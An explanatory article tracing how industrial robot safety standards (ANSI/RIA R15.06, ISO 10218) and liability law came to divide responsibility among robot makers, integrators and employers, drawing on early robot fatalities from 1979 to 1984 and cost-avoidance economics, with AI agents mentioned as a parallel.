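# How industrial robot safety standards divided responsibility among makers, integrators and employers, and what carries over to AI agents

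## What is an industrial robot cell, and who is responsible for it?

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that factories and warehouses use for jobs such as welding, painting, packing, and loading other machines. The International Federation of Robotics put the number in operation in 2025 at 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed that year (The Robot Report, *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide*, 2026).

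Up to three companies are involved in putting a robot arm to work on a shop floor. One builds the arm, another makes it part of an installation for a particular job, and the third employs the people who work beside it. Safety standards, workplace regulation and liability law each divide responsibility among these companies, but not all in the same way. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools or machines with limited step-by-step direction, now reach workplaces through a similar chain. A developer trains the model, and a deployer puts a system built on it to work.

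### From a bare arm to a working cell

The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has a guide for its inspectors on robot installations, such as one that welds steel brackets. The guide, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, lists four main components. Three usually come from the company that builds the robot: the jointed arm, the controller that powers and steers it, and the teach pendant, a portable device that a programmer uses to lead the arm through its movements. At this stage, nothing is attached to the arm's wrist.

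The fourth component is the end-effector, the tool at the end of the arm, which here is a welding torch. The arm, controls and torch together make a robot system. Someone then adds a worktable with clamps, a supply of welding wire and perhaps a conveyor. *Robotics* (2025) calls the system a robot application once it includes this equipment, the brackets and the program for welding them. *Robotics* is the second part of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots.

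A robot cell is the application plus whatever protects people from it. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) points out that laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead of a fence. Roberta Nelson Shea led the ISO group responsible for robot safety and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

Before production starts, a programmer often has to stand inside the protected area. The arm then moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it harder, as a frightened person might, stops the arm. After on-site tests, the cell switches to automatic operation. An operator loads brackets and removes finished parts, while maintenance workers come in to replace worn components, clean sensors and clear faults.

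A bare arm has hazards of its own, such as its moving mass, its electrical supply and the energy stored in its springs and capacitors, but nobody can tell from the arm alone who might be hurt or how. A welding torch adds fumes, sparks, hot surfaces and harmful light. A scope note in ISO's *Robotics*, the part of the standard that covers the robot alone, gives welding as an example of a use that creates additional hazards and leaves those hazards to the design of the application. The workpiece matters too, as ISO illustrates by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. OSHA warns that even robots able to lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

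Two cells with identical equipment can have different hazards because of their layout. For example, one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. OSHA therefore calls for a separate risk assessment of each cell, even within the same plant. A risk assessment is the documented process of finding hazards task by task, rating them and choosing measures to reduce them. The robot's program can also surprise workers, because it may call another program that runs at a different speed or include a movement so rare that they have stopped expecting it.

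An injury may have little to do with the robot arm itself, as one accident in OSHA's guide shows. A worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its normal signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. The possible causes OSHA lists include insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider lockout/tagout (cutting off a machine's energy and locking it off before anyone works on it), but not a defect in the arm.

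ISO (2025) says it split the standard into two parts because hazards vary with how a robot is used. It treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" and only the application as a complete machine.

### Maker, integrator and employer

The maker designs and builds the robot. The integrator combines it with tools, other machines, controls and safeguards for a particular job. OSHA defines an integrator as a company that takes responsibility for this work, whether it does the work itself or hires a subcontractor. The employer, called the "user" in standards, is the company whose workers run, clean and maintain the cell.

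One company can fill two of these roles. Some makers install their own robots for customers, and some employers build their own cells. According to OSHA, an employer that builds its own cell is acting as integrator and should meet the integrator's requirements. Nelson Shea observes that many companies buy equipment and put it together themselves without realising that the second part of ISO 10218 applies to them. Its requirements apply to whoever does the integration, including a factory that attaches a gripper to a new arm.

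These responsibilities also overlap. In a draft of the second part, ISO (2020) warned readers that every requirement could apply to them, even those that seemed to belong to another party. The introduction to the final text omits that warning and keeps a milder sentence about the need for cooperation.

Robot makers tend to be firm about where their responsibility ends. Universal Robots' *Integration and Responsibility*, a page from the company's robot manual, makes whoever integrates the arm responsible for assessing the risks of the complete system, choosing the correct safety settings, adding any safeguards the assessment shows are needed, and keeping the documents. Makers have an obvious interest in this division, but it is close to the one in the standard. It is also practical, because the maker usually cannot know whether the arm will hold a torch or a box of tissues.

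### Four kinds of responsibility

To call a company "responsible" for a robot cell can mean four different things.

Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm, which applies before anyone gets hurt. Technical standards describe what a careful maker, integrator or employer does, and workplace regulation makes some of this legally required.

Responsibility can mean a duty to compensate. An injured employee typically receives workers' compensation benefits without having to prove fault, and may be able to sue a company other than the employer, for example under product liability, the law on harm from defective products.

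Responsibility can mean bearing a cost under a contract. An integrator may promise to reimburse the employer for claims arising from a badly designed guard, or the employer may make the same promise to the integrator. These clauses determine which company pays, and the injured worker is not a party to them.

Finally, responsibility can mean liability to punishment, either a fine for breaking a safety rule or, in serious cases, criminal prosecution. A fine goes to the state and does not pay the worker's hospital costs.

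All four can apply to a single accident, and to different companies. Suppose an integrator leaves a gap in the guarding of the welding cell. The employer notices but runs production anyway, and the arm breaks an operator's wrist. The integrator has not followed the standard. The regulator may fine the employer, whose insurer pays the operator's benefits. The operator may sue the integrator, which may then ask the employer to reimburse it under a clause in the sales contract.

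### What force a standard has

ISO 10218 is a consensus standard, meaning that a committee of interested parties agreed on its text. Nelson Shea counts 160 members in the group that revised it, most of them from robot makers, integrators, accessory suppliers and companies that use robots. These companies know the machines well, but they will also have to pay for whatever the standard requires.

A consensus standard is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. In the United States, OSHA states on its *Robotics* web page that it has no specific standard for the robotics industry, and it reminds readers that the consensus standards listed there are "NOT OSHA regulations". However, OSHA's general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout/tagout, do cover robots.

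The simplest way to make the standard binding is to write it into a contract, which the employer can then enforce. OSHA describes employers requiring compliance with the American edition of the standard in the integrator's statement of work, then checking for it when they accept the cell on site.

Regulators can also use a standard without adopting it. An OSHA notice on the inspectors' guide lists consensus standards and the agency's own rules among the guide's foundations, and NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, records that engineers from the robotics trade association helped update it. The law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* warns employers that the agency may use the guide as a basis for citations under its lockout and machine-guarding rules, or under the General Duty Clause, which obliges employers to keep workplaces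 free of recognised serious hazards. The employer would still be cited for violating the rule or the clause, but the guide would help show that the hazard was well known and that industry had a remedy for it.

An annex to *Robotics* (2025), the British Standards Institution (BSI) edition of the standard, explains that the European Commission requested the standard as "one voluntary means" of meeting the safety requirements of the Machinery Directive. Authorities presume that a machine that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, but only while the Official Journal of the European Union cites the standard. This is called a presumption of conformity. National standards bodies had to adopt the text by September 2025 regardless of citation, and adoption alone does not create the presumption. BSI also warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

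### The order of risk reduction

Robot standards prescribe an order for dealing with each hazard that a risk assessment identifies. The first step is safe design, which means removing the hazard or limiting people's contact with it. If risk remains, the next step is to add safeguards, such as a fence, a gate that stops the robot when opened, or a light curtain. The last step is to address any remaining risk with instructions, warnings, training and protective equipment.

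Suppose the arm in the welding cell can swing close enough to a steel column to crush someone against it. Moving the arm two metres away from the column in the plans is safe design. A gate that stops the robot whenever someone enters is a safeguard. A sign on the column and an hour of training belong to the last step, and they work only if everyone remembers them, even at the end of a night shift.

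Which of these steps is acceptable depends on a risk assessment, which rates how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Under the method that OSHA reproduces, if the resulting risk is medium or higher, the main remedy must be design or safeguarding rather than a warning. However, OSHA notes that protective gear, which ranks lower in effectiveness, can be the best answer to some hazards, such as heat.

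OSHA says that this order places the safeguarding requirements primarily on the maker and the integrator, "and finally on the employer". This is largely because of when each party gets involved. Only the maker can change the joints, brakes and built-in safety functions. The integrator decides where the arm stands, how far it may reach and what stops it. By the time the employer takes over, most chances to change the design cheaply have passed, leaving safe working procedures, supervision, permits, protective equipment and training. An order that began with training would put the most responsibility on the employer, who has the weakest tools. OSHA illustrates this allocation with a diagram from the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body that is now part of the Association for Advancing Automation, so regulators hardly had to force it on the industry.

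OSHA's traditional ranking of controls has five levels, from eliminating a hazard down to protective equipment. OSHA prints it alongside the newer three-step version and expects good risk reduction to agree with the older ranking. The three-step version also states who is responsible for each step. Orr & Reno read the guide as rejecting the five-level ranking, which overstates the change.

Although the standards give most of the safeguarding work to makers and integrators, OSHA, the American regulator, still holds employers responsible for a safe workplace. It tells them that trusting the integrator, or looking the cell over, is not enough.

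### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economics offers a separate argument for dividing duties in this way. It comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, ranked it as the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the branch of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Calabresi proposed to focus less on who was at fault and more on who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That party is the "cheapest cost avoider". If the law makes that party pay for accidents, the party has a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to suffer.

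The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the steel column creates a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crushing injury over the life of the cell, and such an injury costs $2 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000. Suppose also that only one cell in 100 has a column within reach. Fitting a $200 device to every arm then costs 100 × $200 = $20,000 for each column made safe.

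| Who acts | Measure | Cost of measure | Expected injury cost left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Maker | Fit a travel limit to every arm | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Integrator | Move the arm on the drawing | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Employer | Rebuild the finished cell | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Employer | Train workers, halving the risk | $3,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |

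The integrator is the cheapest cost avoider here by a wide margin. For a brake that fails inside a joint, it would be the maker, which can correct the fault once for thousands of arms. For a gate switch that workers have taped over, it would be the employer, the only one of the three that is there to see it. The argument therefore supports dividing responsibility hazard by hazard rather than placing all of it on one company.

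Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, set out three kinds of cost that Calabresi thought the law should minimise together: the cost of injuries and of avoiding them, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the system. These aims can conflict. A small integrator may be best placed to move the arm to prevent injuries but unable to absorb a $2 million claim, whereas a large maker could spread the same loss across the price of every robot it sells.

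Guerra, Parisi and Pi apply this kind of economic reasoning to robot accidents. Under their "manufacturer residual liability" rule, operators and victims are liable for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer is liable for the rest. This gives the manufacturer a reason to invest in safer robots even when everyone else has taken proper care.

The argument works only if the company that could prevent the harm also pays for it. But workers' compensation generally limits what an injured employee can recover from the employer, and a reimbursement clause can shift the integrator's costs to someone else. A duty in a safety standard applies no matter who pays afterwards, which is one reason to state it separately from liability.

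## What did the first robot deaths reveal?

The first known robot deaths happened before any American or international standard set out what makers, integrators and employers each had to do. Courts, labour officials and researchers had to work out afterwards who was responsible, and they disagreed about how far the workers who died were responsible themselves.

### Robert Williams at Flat Rock, 1979

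Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey storage system, where one-ton carts on rubber wheels moved parts on and off the shelves with mechanical arms. A division of Litton Systems had designed and built the system for Ford, so in today's terms Litton was both maker and integrator.

*Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily, reported trial testimony that the machine had apparently been giving workers wrong counts of the parts on the shelves, and that someone had asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts by hand. On the third level, a cart struck him from behind and killed him. Press reports date the death to 25 January 1979, while the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) gives 26 January.

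Litton said the system had a lockout and that Ford let Williams go in while the lockout was off. Williams's family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Both accounts could be partly true, since a machine can have a lockout but no alarm or sensor.

Williams's estate sued Litton and three other companies. It alleged that Litton had negligently designed, made and supplied the system and had failed to warn him of foreseeable dangers. On 9 August 1983 a jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of implied warranty, an unwritten promise that a product is fit for use. It awarded $10 million. A Litton spokesman replied that the equipment "was not at fault".

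Press reports in January 1984 put the award at $15 million, but the later court opinions mention only $10 million. Litton then settled for less than the jury had awarded and did not admit in the agreement that it had been negligent or that the verdict was correct.

Ford was not a defendant in the family's claim because workers' compensation law generally bars employees and their families from suing the employer. Litton tried to recover its money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, but had done neither for Williams.

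The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim against Ford in December 1989. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Justice Levin (1989) explained that a company at fault can still recover from an employer that has expressly agreed to reimburse it, but Ford had made no such agreement. In Levin's view, a promise to train workers is not a promise to pay damages if the training never happens. The compensation law also protected Ford from having to share the cost as a joint wrongdoer. Six justices agreed on the outcome, though only two joined Levin's opinion in full.

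So no court decided whether Ford had broken its promises. Ford paid none of the damages, though if it had broken its promises, it could have prevented the death cheaply by enforcing an existing lockout.

### Kenji Urada at Kawasaki, 1981

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Kawasaki had built the robot under licence from the American company Unimation, so the maker was also the employer. Officials did not announce the death until December. News agencies then reported that Urada had jumped over a safety barrier and accidentally started the robot. They said that opening the barrier would have cut the robot's power.

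In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a study of Japan's special rules for industrial robots, the safety specialist Fujimori (藤森) says Urada was servicing faulty equipment beside the robot when the arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs.

*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) describes a case that closely resembles his, but does not name the worker. The researchers worked at the Japanese Labour Ministry's institute for industrial safety. In their account, a worker noticed a problem with a machine tool that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been stationary behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine.

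If this was Urada, "started the robot by accident" leaves out the most useful detail, that the switch that reconnected the robot must have been within the arm's reach. Otherwise he would have been safe when he used it. Kawaguchi and colleagues also point out that a motionless robot may still be in automatic mode, waiting for a signal from another machine, and can then move without anyone pressing anything.

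The local labour bureau concluded that workers did not know the machines well enough and that regulation was inadequate. Urada's colleagues had not known how to stop the robot. Kawasaki removed it and put fences as tall as a man around the plant's other two robots. Accounts of the case mention no verdict like the one against Litton. The death did lead Japan to add robot rules for employers in 1983.

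### The die-cast operator in Michigan, 1984

The third death happened at a Michigan company with about 280 employees that made die castings, metal parts formed in moulds. The company had bought a used Unimate robot and added it to an existing production line, so it was probably its own integrator, although the published reports do not say who installed the robot. The robot took each casting out of the die-cast machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and placed it in a trim press. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

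NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes how the company had guarded the robot. The safety rail had an interlocked gate that was meant to stop the robot when opened. The rail covered only two sides of the robot's working area, leaving a 32-inch gap between the gate and the die-cast machine and a 19-inch gap between the far end of the rail and the trim press. Anyone could walk in without touching the gate. A steel pole four inches in diameter stood inside, intended to stop the arm if it went out of control.

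At about 1 pm on 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience entered the robot's work area while it was running. He had an air gun, and colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a pole. The robot stalled but kept pushing on his chest.

The man at the next workstation could not see the operator, and heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues could not move the robot with its own teach pendant, so they fetched one from another robot, and that one worked. The operator died in hospital five days later.

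The worker had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident, according to NIOSH's December 1984 alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*. The robot's manufacturer ran the course, which warned operators not to enter the work area while the robot was running. Colleagues had given him the same warning. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, adds that another employee usually did the cleaning, with the robot on hold.

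The operator knew the rule, but he probably did not know about the pinch point. NIOSH thought he had assumed that the area behind the arm was safe. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), who took part in the NIOSH investigation, reported in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* that his managers had not noticed the danger either. A maker's general course can teach people to stay out of a robot's reach, but it can hardly cover hazards specific to their own factory, such as this pole.

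It is not clear whether anyone was legally responsible. NIOSH did not name the company. State labour officials had already investigated, but Sanderson and colleagues do not say what they decided. The company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence. In its first report, NIOSH wrote that the fence made unauthorised entry "impossible". The 1986 article changed this to "more difficult".

### Which death was the first?

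Williams had already been killed in the same state when the operator died in 1984, and the Associated Press had reported the verdict against Litton almost a year before the operator's death. The CDC still called the 1984 death the first documented robot fatality in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". Sanderson and colleagues made the stronger claim that it was the first "publicly documented" case.

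Neither publication mentions Williams, and the reason is uncertain. NIOSH may not have known about him. It learned of the 1984 death from a local medical official, through a voluntary scheme for reporting product-related deaths. Its programme for investigating workplace deaths covered only selected cases, and a system for tracking robot accidents was still being set up when the 1986 article appeared.

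The other possibility is that the Flat Rock machine did not count as a robot. Sanderson and colleagues quote a trade association's definition of a robot as a reprogrammable, multi-functional manipulator, and urge industry and government to agree on a single definition. An engineer might have called Litton's carts an automated warehouse, although the Michigan judges called them robotic. CDC's wording makes the first explanation more likely, but the 1984 death was the first only if the carts are excluded.

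It is also uncertain whether Urada was the first person killed by a robot in Japan. In *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a 1987 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, a Japanese official counted ten such deaths over nine years, a period that began about three years before Urada died.

### Worker error or bad design?

Both the 1986 article and NIOSH's first report on the 1984 death concluded that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. This conclusion had some basis, because the operator had been trained and warned, and colleagues had previously seen him inside the rail while the robot was running.

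Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four deaths in Japan. Experienced workers had gone in to fix a problem, bypassed a safety measure deliberately or by mistake, and been crushed from behind against other equipment. The article also suggests that operators may grow bored or come to think of a robot as a teammate, as the Michigan operator may have done when he nicknamed his robot "Robby".

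NIOSH's December 1984 alert lists seven equipment design measures first, followed by recommendations on training and supervision. The first measure is a physical barrier with interlocked gates. The second is a backup, such as a light curtain or floor sensor, that stops the robot if someone gets past the barrier. Others include more clearance around moving parts and instruments that let workers diagnose faults from outside the barrier.

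The investigators' own evidence supports a stronger criticism of the design than their conclusion suggests, although it is consistent to blame a worker's behaviour for one accident and change the design to prevent the next.

The rail was a weak barrier. The 1986 article says that railings warn people but do not keep them out, and it cites a draft American robot standard from 1984 in support of matching safeguards to the hazard. The pole was worse, because it had been added for safety but created the place where the operator died. NIOSH's advice about such poles became firmer. Its first report warned that they could trap people, the alert recommended barriers around them, and the 1986 article said not to use them.

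The robot's response to the collision was also a design problem. It kept pushing because its programmed movement was not complete. According to Sanderson and colleagues, one American robot maker had already developed a system that reversed the arm when it hit something unexpected. A full fence, a different layout or a robot that backed away might each have saved the operator, even if he had behaved the same way.

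The Japanese evidence for worker error was also weaker than the 1986 article implied. The article cites 18 accidents in which unauthorised entry was "an important factor". Sugimoto, the source for that claim, also co-wrote a paper with Kawaguchi and others that analyses what appear to be the same 18 incidents, but describes them as near-accidents. The paper attributes only two of them (11.2%) to people carelessly approaching a robot. About half involved a fault in the robot itself.

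People also had frequent reasons to go near the robots of the time. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a 1981 survey in which 28.7% of responses reported an average of less than 100 hours between failures, or about two and a half weeks of single-shift work. Williams went in because the machine's counts were wrong, Urada because equipment had developed a fault, and the Michigan operator probably because scrap had piled up on the floor. All three seem to have been doing work that had not been automated.

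The Japanese researchers did not put all the responsibility on makers, because each customer used robots under different conditions. But they objected to making workers responsible for preventing accidents, and wanted robots that could detect people and respond safely.

NIOSH addressed its 1984 alert to company managers, trade-journal editors, robot designers and safety inspectors. It did not mention integrators, even though fences, clearances, lighting and floor markings depend mostly on how someone lays out the cell. Sanderson and colleagues worried about small companies that bought used robots and fitted them into old production lines without much expertise. They suggested that robot makers act as consultants to these companies.

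## How did the standards come to name three parties?

Safety standards eventually gave the integrator a central role, though NIOSH's 1984 alert had left integrators out. The first American robot standard appeared in 1986, and in 2011 an ISO standard put the integrator in charge of a robot cell's safety. Soon afterwards, the American standard stopped setting requirements for employers.

### The first editions, 1986 and 1992

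ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986), known as R15.06, was the first American safety standard for robots. It came out on 13 June 1986 and was only 15 pages long. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, approves national standards but does not write them. A committee sponsored by the Robotic Industries Association wrote this one.

The standard was short but covered most of a robot's life. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) list its subjects as construction, modification, installation, safeguarding, care, testing and start-up, plus training for operators and maintenance workers. It therefore applied to makers, installers and employers. Some of its provisions were only recommendations, such as a top speed of 250 millimetres per second while someone was programming the robot.

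OSHA told its inspectors that they could use the standard when evaluating robot safety. Since OSHA regulates employers, this put the most pressure on them, even though they had the least control over the robot's design.

The association revised R15.06 in 1992. The new edition again covered topics from manufacture to training, and its stated scope did not move any duty from one party to another. It also applied to companies that rebuild or upgrade old robots, which matters for buyers of second-hand robots, such as the Michigan die-casting company.

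ISO published its first robot safety standard, *Manipulating industrial robots*, in January 1992, and it divided the suppliers more clearly. One clause required the robot manufacturer to design and build the robot safely. The next gave similar duties to the "robot system manufacturer/supplier", its term for the integrator. Each had to supply its own documentation. Other clauses covered use, maintenance, installation and training, so ISO still addressed employers too.

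The ISO text was less clear about risk assessment. It said that the risks of installing, programming, using and maintaining a robot system "shall be assessed", but not who must assess them. A maker, an installer and an employer could each have assumed that one of the others was responsible.

### The 1999 edition

The next edition of R15.06, the Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), had 75 pages. According to the trade magazine American Machinist, it took four years to develop, with more than 50 people active on the drafting committee. The standard assigns responsibilities to "manufacturers, integrators, installers, and the user", and it defines the user but not the integrator.

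Makers now had to design robots to stay within a speed limit that had previously only been recommended, even after any single foreseeable malfunction. They also had to state how long the arm takes to stop and how far it moves in that time, which installers need to know to decide where to put a light curtain. A new clause set requirements for the companies that make safety devices such as light curtains, pressure mats and gate switches.

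Employers had the broadest duties. They had to ensure that the robot system was installed correctly, that its safeguards were in place and working, and that staff knew how to use them. So if an integrator installed the system badly, the employer had also failed to meet the standard. Either the employer or the integrator could do the first risk assessment, during design. The employer then had to repeat it after final installation and whenever the system's configuration changed, and keep the latest version on file.

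The foreword places ultimate responsibility for safeguarding, "from a practical standpoint", with "the person(s) themselves", but it is not formally part of the standard. The requirements instead call for safeguards that work without any conscious action by the people they protect, and recommend designing the workspace so that nobody has a reason to bypass the safeguards.

The 1999 edition gave companies two ways to select safeguards. American Machinist reports that the committee responded to comments on the 1992 edition by adding the first, the prescribed method, for companies that did not want to do a risk assessment. Companies that used it had to fit barriers or sensors that stopped all motion when someone entered the cell, and connect them through "control reliable" circuits, in which no single failed component can prevent the robot from stopping.

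The second method was a full risk assessment. It took more work, but it could justify simpler circuits for smaller hazards. The assessor began by imagining the cell without any safeguards and listing each task and its hazards. Each combination then received three ratings:

- **Severity:** an injury was serious if it needed more than first aid.
- **Exposure:** this was frequent if it typically happened more than once an hour, and infrequent if it happened less than once a day or shift. Anything in between was a matter of judgement.
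- **Avoidance:** this was unlikely if the person could not get out of the way in time, or if the robot moved faster than 250 millimetres per second.

The ratings determined the minimum safeguard.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Frequent | Unlikely | Eliminate the hazard or substitute a lesser one; if impossible, block access or stop the hazard |
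| Serious | Frequent | Likely | Block access or stop the hazard, with a control-reliable circuit |
| Serious | Infrequent | Either | Block access or stop the hazard, with a simpler circuit that checks itself for faults |
| Slight | Frequent | Unlikely | Block access or stop the hazard, with a basic safety circuit |
| Slight | Frequent | Likely | Plain barriers, clearance and written procedures |
| Slight | Infrequent | Unlikely | Plain barriers, clearance and written procedures |
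| Slight | Infrequent | Likely | Warnings and training |

The assessor then rated each risk again with the safeguards in place, and added more safeguards until every remaining risk was low enough. The rail with a gap in it at the Michigan die-casting company would have failed under this method. A crushed chest is a serious injury, and for serious injuries the table always required a safeguard that kept people out or stopped the robot, no matter how rarely anyone went in.

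Existing cells were a harder problem because employers had already paid for them. The 1999 edition generally required no changes to a cell that complied with the standard in force at its installation and met two minimum criteria. A person's entry into the robot's restricted space had to interrupt its automatic cycle, and the emergency stop had to comply with the American electrical standard for industrial equipment. Other cells needed a retrofit within 24 months. So did teach pendants used inside the cell if the robot could keep moving after the user let go of the controls.

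The committee narrowed the retrofit rule before publication. According to a catalogue entry, the Robotic Industries Association's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), the second public review "further limits the potential requirements for any retrofit of existing systems". This helped employers with old robot cells, but the entry does not say who asked for the change.

### Who sat on the committee

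The committee that approved the 1999 edition had 33 seats. Robot makers such as ABB, Adept and Motoman held some of them. Ford, General Motors, Caterpillar, John Deere and other large manufacturers represented the companies that used robots. Genesis Systems, which sold complete welding cells, had a seat, and so did the safety sensor maker SICK and the insurer Liberty Mutual. The United Auto Workers held the only union seat.

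The standard lists these members but not how they argued or voted, so their interests are easier to identify than their influence. Robot makers gain if their responsibility ends at the robot's wrist, and they save money if one design is acceptable in every country. Sensor makers benefit from almost any rule that requires sensors. Integrators want clear rules for designing and pricing cells, and they have reason to resist paying for hazards they did not create. Employers want new cells to be safe when they arrive, but they also want to keep using their old ones.

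Workers had the fewest committee seats, even though they had the most at stake in how responsibility was divided. The small employers that Sanderson and colleagues had worried about also seem to have had little direct representation, though the Society of the Plastics Industry may have spoken for some of them.

The association was not neutral. ANSI's page *RIA* lists robot makers, users, integrators, component suppliers, research groups and consulting firms among the association's members. The association also sells the standards, and conferences and training about them.

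### Splitting the robot from the cell

Soon after finishing the 1999 edition, the American committee turned to the international standard. Jeff Fryman, who directed standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, recalled in *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved* (2012) that the 1999 edition became the "seed" for the new ISO text, which split its content into one part for the robot and another for integration, installation and use. The Americans had plenty of opportunity to defend their approach because, according to Fryman's *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* (2010), they had sent a delegation to all 25 meetings of the ISO working group, which by 2010 included ten countries.

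Part 1, ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), came first. It covers only the robot, and Fryman (2008), in *New RIA Technical Report on Robot Safety*, noted that it addressed only robot makers. But the limit of makers' responsibilities was less sharp than it later became. According to a note in the German summary of Part 1, robot designers were to take account of the extra hazards of uses such as welding and laser cutting, an instruction the 2025 edition no longer includes.

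The United States adopted Part 1 in 2007 as a possible substitute for the robot clause of R15.06. The other 13 clauses stayed in force. Integrators could now receive new robots with optional features that the 1999 edition did not cover, but ISO had not finished the part that would explain how to install them. In 2008 the association published a technical report to fill the gap, using some of the material meant for Part 2.

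Part 2 followed in July 2011. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2011) defines the integrator as the entity that designs, provides, manufactures or assembles robot systems and "is in charge of the safety strategy", including the protective measures and how the controls connect. According to a note, the integrator can be a manufacturer, an assembler, an engineering company or the user.

The introduction to ISO's Part 2 already contained a warning about overlap among the parties' duties, and the warning reappeared in the 2020 draft.

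The United States then adopted both parts together as R15.06-2012, which ANSI approved on 28 March 2013, according to the Robotic Industries Association's *ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012 American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2013). The most important duty it transferred was risk assessment. Under the 1999 edition, the user or the integrator could do the first assessment, and a company could avoid it by following the prescribed method. Fryman wrote in 2012 that the integrator was now responsible for assessing the risks of every system.

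This put the duty on the party that chooses the layout. But Nelson Shea (2012), in *ANSI/RIA R15.06 in Revision*, warned that compliance would require more knowledge of how to design safety systems, including a quantitative method for rating how reliably their controls work. She reported that the committee was still struggling to make this requirement "reasonably achievable".

### What happened to the employer's duties

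Employers did not fit easily into the new structure. Nelson Shea explained that ISO writes its machine safety standards for equipment suppliers, not users. *The latest in robot safety standards* goes further, stating that ISO standards "are not permitted to address user requirements". ISO's 1992 robot standard had clauses on use and training, so if that is a rule, ISO did not apply it to robots then.

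The American committee planned to put the missing duties back. In 2010 Fryman promised that the new R15.06 would contain the full ISO text plus "specific requirements for the 'user' stakeholder". Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *New robot safety standard draft released* (2011) reported that the draft, which the Americans were developing with Canada's standards body, contained both. Nelson Shea described the same plan in early July 2012.

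By the end of that month, Fryman was writing that the committee's efforts would shift to separate guidance documents, most of them for users. The finished standard did not fulfill the earlier promise. The Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019) states that the 2012 edition "does not include requirements or guidance to the user" and only implies the user's responsibilities.

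None of these documents explains what happened to the additions. A likely reason is that they conflicted with the new edition's main attraction, a single text for every country. Fryman had emphasised that companies could move a system built in one country to another and still comply. Separate American requirements for employers would not necessarily have changed the machine, but they would have made the American text different.

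The 2019 report, R15.706, filled much of the gap with advice. It covers the employer's part in risk assessment, staff training, changes to equipment, and dealings with integrators. It advises employers to agree on a written statement of work, review the design, and test the cell at the supplier's factory and again on site. The report also covers practical matters such as floor layout, power supply, and variation in the materials the robot will handle.

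However, a technical report of this kind cannot contain binding requirements. The report uses "shall" and "should" only to show how important each point is. In 1999 an employer that skipped its risk assessment after installation failed to meet the standard. Twenty years later, the equivalent advice was in a voluntary supplement that the employer had to know about and buy separately. Advice on existing cells had also moved to a supplement, as OSHA notes in its list of the association's technical reports.

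Employers' legal duties did not shrink in the same way, because OSHA's rules still applied. But the standard was where employers could find detailed guidance on good practice, and from 2013 to 2019 the current edition was written mainly for their suppliers. The 2025 edition of R15.06 corrected this by adding a third part for users, as ANSI describes.

### Did accidents cause the revisions?

The evidence that the standards were responses to deaths and injuries is strongest at the beginning of this history. OSHA's 1987 guidelines recommend the new standard and describe ten accidents in Japan, Sweden and the United States. One is clearly the Michigan death, and another closely resembles the Japanese case that Kawaguchi and colleagues described.

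But these guidelines give the regulator's reasons, not the committee's. OSHA said it acted because robots were spreading quickly and injury rates might rise. A draft of the American standard existed in 1984, so the committee had probably started work before NIOSH issued its alert in December of that year. The 1983 verdict against Litton may have made robot makers more eager for written rules, but that is speculation.

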